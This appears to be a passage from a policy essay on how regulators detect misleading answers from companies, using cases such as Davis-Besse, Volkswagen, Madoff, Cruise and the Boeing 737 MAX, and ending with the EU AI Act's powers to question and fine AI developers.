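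Reviewers may also miss errors because they are looking for something else. The SEC has increasingly asked companies about business with countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, raising the subject in 2% of its letters in 2005 and 12% in 2018. Hills and colleagues found that when a letter did so, it contained fewer accounting questions and detection of accounting errors was 44% to 65% lower. The researchers acknowledge that companies that trade with these countries may have more complicated accounts, but the result held after several attempts to allow for this. Questions about other business risks had no such effect.

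Kubic found that reviewers were also more likely to miss errors when they had more work than usual, for example because many companies were going public. Reviewers would probably also miss more errors if a regulator shortened its deadlines without adding staff.

### Missing data in chemical dossiers

Reviewers look much more effective when the law specifies what a file must contain. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, companies register substances by submitting safety data to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The rules list the tests the agency expects for a given substance and quantity, so a reviewer can compare the file with the list.

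ECHA finds gaps in most of the dossiers it checks. In 2018 it checked 286 registrations and asked for more information in 211 (74%), according to the Food Packaging Forum. In 2025 its 214 checks led to 208 requests for data, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). These figures are poor estimates of how many dossiers are deficient overall, because ECHA concentrates on those it suspects of having gaps. The British regulator checked 38 registrations of substances new to its market and asked for more data in only 6, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2024 (Article 54 reporting)*.

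Companies do not always fill the gaps that reviewers find. In 2025 ECHA received 241 replies to its information requests, including requests from earlier years, and judged 70% of the replies sufficient. It urged national authorities to take enforcement action on the rest. Between 2009 and 2025 ECHA examined only 16,100 dossiers, or 23.5% of those submitted, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*.

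These records provide much more evidence about missing tests than about misreported ones. If a company submits every test on the list but misreports one, its dossier still passes the comparison.

### Studies that left no gap

A dossier can also satisfy the list and still lack something important. EU law requires a company seeking approval for a pesticide to report every safety study it has conducted or justify leaving one out. The law does not generally require a developmental neurotoxicity study, in which scientists expose pregnant rats to a substance and examine the brains and behaviour of their young. A dossier without one therefore looks complete, whether or not the company has done the study.

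Mie and Rudén found omissions by comparing two regulators' files. They identified 35 such studies that companies had given to the EPA, then looked for each in the latest EU dossier for the same pesticide. Nine (26%) were missing, and they could find no justification for any of the omissions. EU authorities had learned of four of the nine without the researchers' help, and the researchers told them about the other five.

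Mie and Rudén judge that three of the missing studies affected EU decisions once officials had seen them, and that four more could. For abamectin, an insecticide, Syngenta had sponsored a study in 2005 and a repeat in 2007, but EU officials had neither when they approved the substance in 2008. After obtaining the studies years later, officials lowered the amount they considered safe to consume, which meant restricting or ending some uses, such as on apples.

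The ethoprophos study was among the nine. When another company, AMVAC, applied to renew the approval in 2016, its dossier summarised seven of the eight studies of reproduction and development that officials had considered for the original approval. It left out the one in which the EPA had found unusually active pups. The European Food Safety Authority, which already had the older EU evaluation discussing that study, noticed the omission in 2017. A reviewer with only the new dossier would have had little reason to suspect that a study was missing.

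The researchers could not establish why the studies were missing. In several cases one company had paid for the study and another had applied for approval, so the sponsor may never have told the applicant about it. The missing results were not always unfavourable. For the pesticide fenamiphos, the applicant asked officials to waive the requirement for a neurotoxicity study, although such a study had existed since 2004. When officials obtained it, they found no effect on the developing brain, only changes in a blood enzyme at the highest dose.

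The 26% figure applies to one kind of test and excludes studies that companies gave to neither regulator. It still shows the limit of expert review of a single file. The European reviewers could not treat the company's silence as bad news because they did not know it had anything to disclose.

### What a reviewer's suspicion is worth

Suppose 5% of the answers a regulator receives are misleading, and a reviewer flags 60% of the misleading answers and 10% of the honest ones as suspicious. Out of 1,000 answers, the reviewer flags 30 of the 50 misleading ones and 95 of the 950 honest ones. Of the 125 flagged answers, 24% are misleading. Of the 875 answers without a flag, 20 are misleading, or about 2%.

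The same reviewer would do very differently with more or less honest operators:

| Share of all answers that mislead | Flags per 1,000 answers | Flags that are right | Unflagged answers that still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 105 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 125 | 24% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 200 | 60% | 10% |

Since three out of four flags are wrong in the 5% case, a flag is a good reason to ask another question or demand the raw data, but a poor basis for an accusation. The regulator can reduce false alarms by training reviewers to recognise innocent explanations. Halving the false alarms would make 39% of flags right, but the same 20 misleading answers would get through. If reviewers instead learned to catch 90% of misleading answers, only 5 would get through, though 32% of flags would be right.

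The 60% in this example is higher than the rates researchers have measured. If the reviewer caught only a third of misleading answers, close to the rate at which the SEC catches accounting errors, nearly 4% of the unflagged answers would still be misleading, only slightly below the 5% before review.

The errors that reviewers miss also add up across an application. Suppose an application contains 40 answers that the reviewer did not flag. If each has a 2.3% chance of being misleading, independently of the others, there is a 60% chance that at least one is misleading. In practice, a dishonest operator may mislead several times in the same application, so the misleading answers would be concentrated in fewer applications.

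Adding reviewers helps most when they miss different things. Three reviewers who each catch a third of the errors would together catch about 70% if they caught them independently. But reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same things, such as the context of a study or income taxes. Regulators often divide the work among different specialists instead, who can miss errors that fall between their subjects.

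### Who knew what about the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. It could move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when instruments detected both a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a strong g-force. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could activate it.

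The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing this change. Knowledge of it was uneven:

| Group | What it knew about MCAS | Its part in the approval |
|---|---|---|
| FAA flight-test staff | Boeing had extended it to low speeds | Evaluated how the aircraft flew |
| FAA certification engineers | Key engineers said they did not know of the change | Judged whether the design met safety rules |
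| FAA pilot-training specialists | Those responsible said they did not know of the change | Decided what training pilots needed |
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Had access to the company's own design work | Approved much of that work on the FAA's behalf |

In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training specialists to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They agreed, and their 2017 report on pilot training did not mention the software. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with US prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training specialists about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot the following year.

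The deception that Boeing admitted worked even though the FAA's own flight-test staff knew the fact that contradicted what its training specialists believed. The two groups might have discovered the problem by talking to each other, but neither had a clear reason to, because each had a description of MCAS that seemed complete for its purpose.

In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, also found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments, and that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of the software as a complete, integrated function. The FAA needed someone responsible for the whole function, and a rule that any change to it be sent to every group that had relied on the old description. More expertise in any one group would not have fixed the problem.

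### Experts on the operator's payroll

The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Early in the 737 MAX project, it delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, which described how Boeing would show that the aircraft met the rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the inspector general. The delegated work included the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

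There are serious reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and the agency's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation also lets the agency keep its own experts for whatever is new or dangerous. But the agency depends partly on the manufacturer's description to decide what is new or dangerous. Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would operate only in rare conditions, and it was reasonable to delegate MCAS based on that description.

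Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. A US House committee reported in 2020 that it had found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test. An independent reviewer might not have known of the test either, but could have asked what evidence supported the assumption about pilots.

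Employees who review their own company's work may also find it hard to object. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The survey does not establish that pressure changed any decision about MCAS. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to check the assumptions about pilots that underlie a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature.

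Economists call a regulator "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. A regulator that depends on an operator's experts can be just as lenient without any such loyalty. It needs to hire its own engineers, but hiring doesn't address the problem of managers who overrule the engineers they already have.

It is hard to tell from a regulator's questions whether it has been captured. Earlier research had found that politically connected companies were less likely to face SEC enforcement, which suggested favouritism. But *Is the SEC captured?* (Heese, Khan and Ramanna, 2017) found that these companies received more comment-letter reviews, which covered more issues and involved more senior staff. An agency could still question a powerful company closely and hesitate to punish it.

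Deference on technical points is similarly ambiguous. The SEC sometimes asks managers for their analysis of whether an accounting error is large enough to matter. It rarely challenges their judgement, even though they often dismiss errors above the customary 5% threshold. Andrew Acito, who studied these exchanges with two colleagues, suggested the agency may fear making managers so cautious that they correct trivial errors, according to Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal*. If so, the reviewers noticed the issue but left the decision to the company.

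## Checking answers against evidence the operator does not control

Researchers found nine pesticide studies missing from EU dossiers by comparing the dossiers with another regulator's files. Corroboration means checking an answer against evidence that the operator does not control. It can catch a false answer that an expert would accept after reading only the operator's account.

To corroborate an answer, a reviewer works out what else would have to be true if the answer were right, and then checks whether it is. If a fund manager says he holds a million shares for a client, the depository's records of his firm's holdings should show at least a million shares. If they show a thousand, he has to explain the difference, however convincing he sounded in the interview.

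The comparison is useful only if the operator could not have shaped the evidence and the evidence would probably look different if the answer were false. The manager's own account statements do not meet the first condition, because he writes them. A bank's letter confirming that he has an account does not meet the second, because he would have one whether or not his answer was true.

### Where outside evidence comes from

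A regulator can inspect the equipment directly if the disputed fact would leave a physical trace. Corrosion on a reactor lid is visible to anyone who gets close enough, regardless of what the plant has recorded. But the operator usually controls access and may say that an area is out of reach or that the inspection would require shutting down the plant.

A product may behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did, so a measurement is more convincing if the operator doesn't know when or how it will happen.

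Banks, suppliers, customers and exchanges keep records for their own purposes, so an operator would need their help to falsify those records. Each third party's records cover only the transactions it was involved in, so a missing transaction is strong evidence against the operator only if it should have appeared there.

Other regulators may have a different account of the facts because they asked earlier or asked a different question. A regulator comparing accounts needs to find out where the other agency got its information, because two agencies that copied the same company statement have only one source.

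Current and former employees can reveal things that no outside record contains. They may know only part of the story or have a grievance against the company, but the regulator doesn't have to take their word for what happened. It can use what they say to decide which record to request.

The regulator should get outside evidence directly from its source. An operator can more easily alter or withhold a bank statement that it forwards itself than one that the bank sends to the regulator.

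A contradiction from outside records can be much stronger evidence that an answer is misleading than a reviewer's suspicion. In the earlier example, a reviewer flagged 125 of 1,000 answers, and 30 of those were misleading. Suppose the regulator checks all 125 against outside records that contradict 90% of misleading answers and, because of clerical errors, 1% of honest ones. The records will contradict about 28 answers, of which 27 will be misleading.

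This does nothing about the 20 misleading answers that the reviewer didn't flag. A regulator that checks only answers that look suspicious will keep missing the operators that are best at avoiding suspicion. If it also checked 50 of the 875 unflagged answers at random, it would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one of the 20.

### Davis-Besse: an inspection that came too late

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. Its reactor core sits inside a steel vessel, in water at about 315°C and more than 130 times atmospheric pressure. The vessel's lid had 69 nozzles so that the plant could raise and lower its control rods. In the 1990s some plants of this type began to develop cracks where the nozzles met the lid. If a nozzle broke, the pressure could shoot it out of the lid and let the cooling water escape.

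In August 2001 the NRC sent Bulletin 2001-01 to the owners of such plants. It asked how susceptible each plant was to cracking, what the owner had done to detect cracks and what the owner planned to do next. An owner that did not intend to inspect the lid by 31 December had to justify running the plant after that date, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). Unlike an applicant that receives a request for additional information, these owners already had licences, so the NRC would have to order a running plant to shut down if it found an answer unconvincing.

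FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for early 2002. It sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections made waiting safe. In *Response to NRC Bulletin 2001-01 for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, Guy Campbell, the company's vice-president for nuclear operations, affirmed that the statements were true to the best of his knowledge.

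Prosecutors later alleged that two FirstEnergy employees and a contractor had lied about inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000. The three allegedly claimed that engineers had inspected parts of the lid they could not inspect, and had completed corrosion checks they had not completed. The two employees were also charged with giving the NRC photographs with misleading captions, which suggested that viewing conditions had been generally good. FirstEnergy admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements.

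The NRC did not immediately accept the letters. An index of NRC documents lists a memorandum to the commissioners about issuing an order to Davis-Besse, and NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, says the agency prepared a shutdown order and then shelved it. At a public meeting on 28 November, FirstEnergy presented a revised estimate of the accident risk. It also promised to shut the plant on 16 February 2002 and inspect the nozzles then, according to the NRC's *Status of the Staff's Review*.

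The NRC let the plant run until February. In an agency document quoted by NIRS, the NRC acknowledged that the risk might exceed its normal guidelines but concluded that it would not be an undue risk to the public. Such a risk estimate depends on the condition of the equipment, and the NRC was relying heavily on FirstEnergy for information about that condition.

The NRC's own inspectors had seen indications of leaks and corrosion at the plant, but they did not recognise their importance or fully pass the information on, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). GAO concluded that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion. The agency objected, in a letter from the NRC (2004), that a draft of GAO's report did not give a balanced account of its actions. Even so, the specialists judging the letters needed the kind of evidence the inspectors had seen.

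In March 2002, while the plant was shut down, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away the steel.

The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, which it called the largest fine in its history (NRC, 2006). It also barred four former employees from the nuclear industry (EHS Today, *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry*, 2006). FirstEnergy paid another $28 million under its agreement with prosecutors, including $4.3 million for community projects. Juries later convicted the two indicted employees and acquitted the contractor.

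The Justice Department said the financial penalty reflected the revenue FirstEnergy had earned by delaying the inspection. A penalty of that size is too small to deter a company that thinks it may escape detection. FirstEnergy lost much more because Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, but the damaged lid caused that shutdown, and the same false statements might have cost the company nothing if the lid had been sound.

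### Volkswagen: questions backed by measurements

Before a manufacturer can sell a car model in the United States, the EPA has to certify that it meets emissions limits. California's Air Resources Board (CARB) enforces the state's own limits. Both relied on laboratory tests, which Volkswagen's diesel cars passed. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that the cars produced much more pollution on the road, and the regulators asked Volkswagen why.

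According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), Volkswagen denied using a defeat device, which is software that detects an emissions test and changes how the car runs. The EPA later wrote in its notice of violation that the company had instead blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014, Volkswagen recalled cars, supposedly to fix the problem.

US prosecutors alleged that several employees knew the real reason and chose to disclose as little as possible. One of them, Oliver Schmidt, lied to the regulators in meetings and conference calls, according to Automotive Fleet's account of the criminal complaint. Schmidt later pleaded guilty and received a seven-year prison sentence.

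The regulators gave Volkswagen time to try its repair. This was reasonable given what they knew, because faults cause high emissions more often than conspiracies do. The regulators' own laboratory results also supported the company. The software turned the full emissions controls on only during a test, so repeating the standard test would have produced the same result.

CARB tested cars repaired in the recall, in the laboratory and on the road, and found only a limited improvement. It then broadened its tests to look for the cause. According to the notice of violation, none of the faults that Volkswagen suggested could explain the results.

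Volkswagen also needed the regulators to certify its diesel cars for the 2016 model year, and they made clear that they would not do so until the company explained the emissions. On 3 September 2015, at a meeting in El Monte, California, a Volkswagen manager formally admitted that the company had installed a defeat device.

The EPA issued its notice of violation 15 days later. The cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and prosecutors charged six executives and employees, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Volkswagen had already agreed to a settlement of about $15 billion with the US environmental authorities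 and car owners.

Volkswagen's admission covered only 475,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines, while its guilty plea covered about 590,000 vehicles, including models with larger engines. The company's general counsel also acknowledged in court that employees had continued deleting files and other evidence after the admission. A regulator that gets a confession therefore still has to corroborate it and secure the operator's records quickly.

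### Madoff: outside records that nobody checked

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known brokerage in New York and also managed money for wealthy clients and investment funds. He claimed to buy shares in large US companies and limit losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. He was actually running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones.

Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six substantial complaints that should have made it ask whether Madoff was trading at all. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency responded with three examinations and two investigations but never verified the trades with an independent party (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*).

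In 2004 and 2005, two teams of SEC examiners questioned Madoff, mainly about whether he was front-running, which means trading ahead of his customers' orders for his own benefit. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), managers had chosen this subject for the first team because it was the group's area of expertise. The hedge fund manager whose complaint prompted the examination had raised several other serious concerns, including whether Madoff traded options in the amounts he claimed.

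Madoff's answers changed during the questioning. He first said he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". When an examiner looked into his options trading, Madoff said he had stopped using options in the strategy, which contradicted press reports and one of the complaints. He was vague about who carried out his trades, but the examiners relied on what he told them.

The teams did not check further partly because they were inexperienced and did not understand how trades are settled. The first team may also have worried that contacting Madoff's clients would disrupt his business, and the second thought it might face legal liability for contacting the funds that invested with him. The first team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry regulator, for trading data, but never sent it because the team thought the data would take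 too long to review. Managers then moved the team to another project, and it never finished the examination.

The SEC did receive some outside evidence. Madoff had told the second team that Barclays, a British bank, cleared trades for him in London. The SEC wrote to Barclays, which replied that Madoff's recently opened account showed no recent transactions and that he also had a relationship with its UK affiliate. The SEC did not contact the affiliate. In a later investigation, staff asked NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. NASD said he held none, and the staff took no further steps.

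In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which records the shares that brokers hold. He expected them to call DTC and expose him within days, according to the ABA Journal, but they never checked.

After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the inspector general hired the consulting firm FTI to do the checks that examiners had not done. FTI compared the statements Madoff gave to funds investing with him against outside records. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reported another comparison.

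| What Madoff's statements showed for his clients | Madoff's claim | Outside record for his firm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in 14 large companies held for one fund, 26 January 2005 | 35,682,300 | 90,200 | 396 to 1 |
| Large-company shares held for one fund, 31 January 2005 | $2.5 billion | under $18 million | more than 138 to 1 |
| Oracle shares traded for one fund manager, 14 March 2005 | 1,643,600 | about 136,850 | 12 to 1 |

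The true discrepancies were larger, because Madoff also claimed to trade for other funds and the outside records included his brokerage's own business. A clerical error would not produce gaps this large. An examiner could have noticed them without understanding his strategy or judging his honesty.

FTI knew about the fraud when it chose what to compare, so its success doesn't show that every outside record would have exposed Madoff. FTI could not verify his options trading because the data were incomplete. On some days one fund's statements showed only US Treasury bills, which institutions outside the United States could have held. Madoff also claimed to trade shares in Europe, which might have seemed to explain why US records showed little trading. But the share holdings gave the SEC a simple check whose results would be hard for Madoff to explain away.

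The SEC came close to making that check in 1992. During their first examination, staff obtained DTC records from Madoff instead of from DTC. Kotz believed there was an excellent chance that the SEC would have uncovered the fraud if it had asked DTC directly.

Some private investors had less power than the SEC to demand information, but concluded from the same warning signs that investing with Madoff was unwise. An investor can keep its money elsewhere on suspicion alone, while the SEC needed evidence before it could act. The SEC could have obtained that evidence with a letter, but its staff mostly went back to Madoff for another explanation.

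Madoff was sentenced to 150 years in prison, and the SEC's examination office accepted all 37 of the inspector general's recommendations. One would require examiners to verify a sample of trades or balances with independent parties whenever an examination involves specific allegations of fraud, and another would give examiners direct access to the industry's databases. The harm from the earlier examinations was harder to repair. Madoff had told hesitant investors about them to establish his credibility, and some investors were reassured that the SEC had found no fraud.

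### Cruise: a report that omitted what the video showed

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath it, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres).

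Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The report was supposed to include a written description of what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise filed its report the next day without mentioning the dragging, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A further report ten days after the crash did not correct the omission.

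Cruise employees also briefed NHTSA by video call on 3 October. They did not mention the dragging in their spoken summary. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems prevented that part from playing. They sent NHTSA a copy of the video the same day.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials, according to a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors had hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed the report with another of its regulators. The lawyers concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose the dragging by letting the "video speak for itself", expecting officials to watch the whole video and ask questions. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the initial collision, so they told officials about the other driver and left out what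 their own car did next.

It is less clear here than in the other cases how far officials believed this account. NHTSA had the full video within hours of the call and opened an investigation into Cruise's cars two weeks later. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, let Cruise keep operating for three weeks. The DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the video on 3 October. Cruise employees said they had played or tried to play all of it, and a forensic review could not establish which version the DMV saw.

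The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. On 3 October, the same day the DMV apparently got an incomplete account, Cruise showed the full video without technical problems to San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments and discussed the dragging with them. The DMV could have found out sooner by calling one of those departments.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine to resolve a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. The fine was trivial for a subsidiary of General Motors, but the suspension stopped Cruise's driverless service in California.

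Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that Cruise meant to be open deserves some caution. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but did not interview any of the regulators who said Cruise had misled them. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law at Stanford University, pointed out that the lawyers were still reviewing documents when they published the report. Failed video calls could explain what happened in the meetings, but not why Cruise left the dragging out of a written report and failed to add it ten days later.

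The video came from Cruise, which could have withheld it, so it is not strictly corroboration. Journalists received a version that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman. But raw footage is harder to slant than a written summary, and here the two conflicted. A reviewer can find such a discrepancy only by watching the whole video and comparing it with the report, even if the company has already explained what the video shows.

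### What the four cases have in common

| | Davis-Besse | Volkswagen | Madoff | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is it safe to run the plant past December 2001 without inspecting the lid? | Why do the cars pollute more on the road than in the laboratory? | Who are your clients, and how do you carry out your trades? | What happened before, during and after the crash? |
| Answer | Past inspections were adequate | Technical faults and unusual driving conditions | Changing and vague accounts | A description without the dragging |
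| Why it stood for a time | The NRC relied on the owner's inspection history and risk estimate | Faults were plausible, and the cars passed the standard test | Examiners did not verify it with outsiders | Some officials lacked the full video, and Cruise did not point out the dragging |
| What exposed the truth | Physical inspection | New measurements, repeated questions and withheld certification | Madoff's confession | The full video and contact between agencies |
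| Time to exposure | About 6 months | More than a year | 16 years from the first SEC examination | Hours for NHTSA, up to three weeks for the DMV |
| Main consequences | $33 million in penalties | $4.3 billion in penalties and a settlement of about $15 billion | 150 years in prison | $500,000 fine and loss of the California permit |

The regulator did not establish the truth from the operator's first answers in any of the four cases. Questioning did not fail in all of them, though, because Volkswagen later admitted its deception when questioned.

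The regulators needed both the road tests and the questions. The tests showed that something was wrong but not what caused it, and Volkswagen answered the questions with false explanations for more than a year. But because the regulators had asked for a cause, CARB could test those explanations one by one. Once the measurements had ruled out the innocent explanations, Volkswagen had little left to say, and the threat to withhold certification of its 2016 models made further delay expensive. The published accounts don't show whether the company would have confessed without that threat, but it is hard to see how the regulators could have justified withholding certification without the measurements.

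Questions helped in the other cases too, though less directly. The NRC accepted false answers about Davis-Besse, but its bulletin led FirstEnergy to promise the nozzle inspection during which workers found the cavity. Investigators obtained Madoff's DTC account number by questioning him, but failed to use it. Because NHTSA had asked for details of what happened after the crash, Cruise's omission was a clear defect in a required report, and prosecutors could later use it against the company.

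When evidence contradicted an answer, the EPA and CARB could withhold a certificate until Volkswagen gave a satisfactory explanation, whereas the NRC would have had to close a licensed plant. This may be one reason the NRC accepted a promise to inspect later, although it had the power to insist.

In three of the cases, part of the regulator or another public body already held information that could have exposed the problem sooner. NRC inspectors had seen signs of corrosion, SEC staff had the replies from Barclays and NASD, and San Francisco's agencies had discussed the dragging with Cruise. As with the Boeing 737 MAX, the people who held the contradicting evidence often weren't those who relied on the answer, or they didn't recognise what the evidence meant.

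### Why known cases cannot give a detection rate

We know about these four cases because the deception eventually failed. If Davis-Besse's lid had been intact, nobody might have looked closely at the inspection claims. Volkswagen might have kept selling its cars for years if the West Virginia researchers had tested only other manufacturers' models.

Suppose three regulators have each exposed four false answers. The first received 5 false answers in total, the second 40 and the third 400. Their detection rates are 80%, 10% and 1%, but they look the same to anyone who counts only the known cases. The regulators can't work out their own rates either, since they don't know how many false answers they accepted.

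Known cases are also unlikely to be typical. A false claim is easier to expose if later events publicly contradict it, as happened with Facebook's answer about WhatsApp. The four cases may therefore lead readers to overestimate how often false claims are exposed, and how often an outside event rather than a regulator exposes them.

The bias can also make questioning look less effective than it is. If an operator plans to hide a failed test but reports it when a reviewer asks for the full list, no scandal or official inquiry follows, and the correspondence shows only an ordinary question and an honest answer. Nobody can count the times an operator decided not to lie because it expected a reviewer to ask for the evidence.

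To estimate how many false answers it accepts, a regulator would have to check a random sample of accepted answers against outside records. The researchers who compared pesticide files came closer to this than an account of famous frauds can, because they began with a list of studies and looked for every one. If a regulator checked a random sample of 200 accepted answers and found none false, up to about 1.5% of all its accepted answers could still be false. That limit would apply only to falsehoods that the outside records could reveal.

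## Legal powers to question frontier AI developers

Volkswagen finally explained its cars' emissions partly because US regulators could refuse to certify its next models. The European Commission does not license developers of general-purpose AI models, so it cannot withhold approval in the same way. Until August 2026, it also could not require them to answer questions. The EU AI Act imposed duties on these developers from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce those duties only a year later, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In the meantime, its AI Office had to rely on the developers' cooperation.

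### From a conversation to a fine

The Commission's online edition of the AI Act sets out these powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Step | What the Commission can do | When | What can lead to a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Discuss the matter with the developer, through the AI Office | Optional, before any of the steps below | Article 101 lists no fine for declining |
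| Information request (Article 91) | Demand the documentation that the Act requires, and anything else it needs to assess compliance | No earlier step required | Not answering, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Refusing access to the model |
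| Measures (Article 93) | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Ignoring the measure |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers to request information, evaluate models and impose measures as an escalating sequence. However, the Commission can evaluate a model without first requesting information if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's scientific panel can prompt such an evaluation with a formal alert. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

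The Act sets no limits on what the two sides may discuss in a structured dialogue. The NRC lets an applicant ask in private what a question means, but not try out an answer. A developer could use the dialogue to find out which answer would satisfy the AI Office before having to give one. The office could also learn which records exist and then ask for them by name. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

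The power to restrict or recall a model gives the Commission some of the leverage that US regulators had over Volkswagen, but an AI developer can sell a model without prior approval, and the Commission has to justify stopping it. In urgent cases the Commission can order a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, so a late answer alone would not be enough.

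### Which failures to answer are punishable

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An honest mistake can lead to a fine only if the developer was careless, so a developer that searched its records properly but missed an incident should not be fined. Lawyers may reply on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for what they write.

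Whether an answer under Article 91 is incomplete presumably depends on the question. The article has no equivalent of the NRC's rule, under which an applicant can break the law by omitting a material fact that nobody asked about. A separate duty to report serious incidents fills part of this gap for the most capable models.

It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a developer for misleading it in a dialogue or in documents handed over voluntarily. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request "or" for supplying misleading information, and the second ground does not mention a request. The Commission could read it as covering any information a developer supplies. The developer could reply that Article 91 requires a warning about fines, which it never received. The Commission can avoid this dispute by formally requesting any important information it first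 received informally.

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum therefore applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The rate is three times the 1% that EU merger law allowed for Facebook's misleading answer about WhatsApp.

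The 7% ceiling given in some press reports applies to uses of AI that the Act bans outright, such as apps that make fake nude images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that a company that breaks such a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover.

Christoph instead understates the maximum fine, giving 1% or €7.5 million for developers that ignore a request or refuse access to a model. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for these cases. Christoph's figures match those in a different rule, described by Mondaq, for providers of AI systems that give false information to national authorities.

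Because the maximum fine is the same for refusing to answer as for the underlying violation, a developer can't reduce its maximum fine by openly refusing. If the maximum were 1% of turnover for refusing and 3% for the violation, a developer with a serious violation to hide could limit its losses by staying silent.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

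### Whether a "simple request" is compulsory

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". That label is confusing because a company does not have to answer a simple request in EU antitrust procedure.

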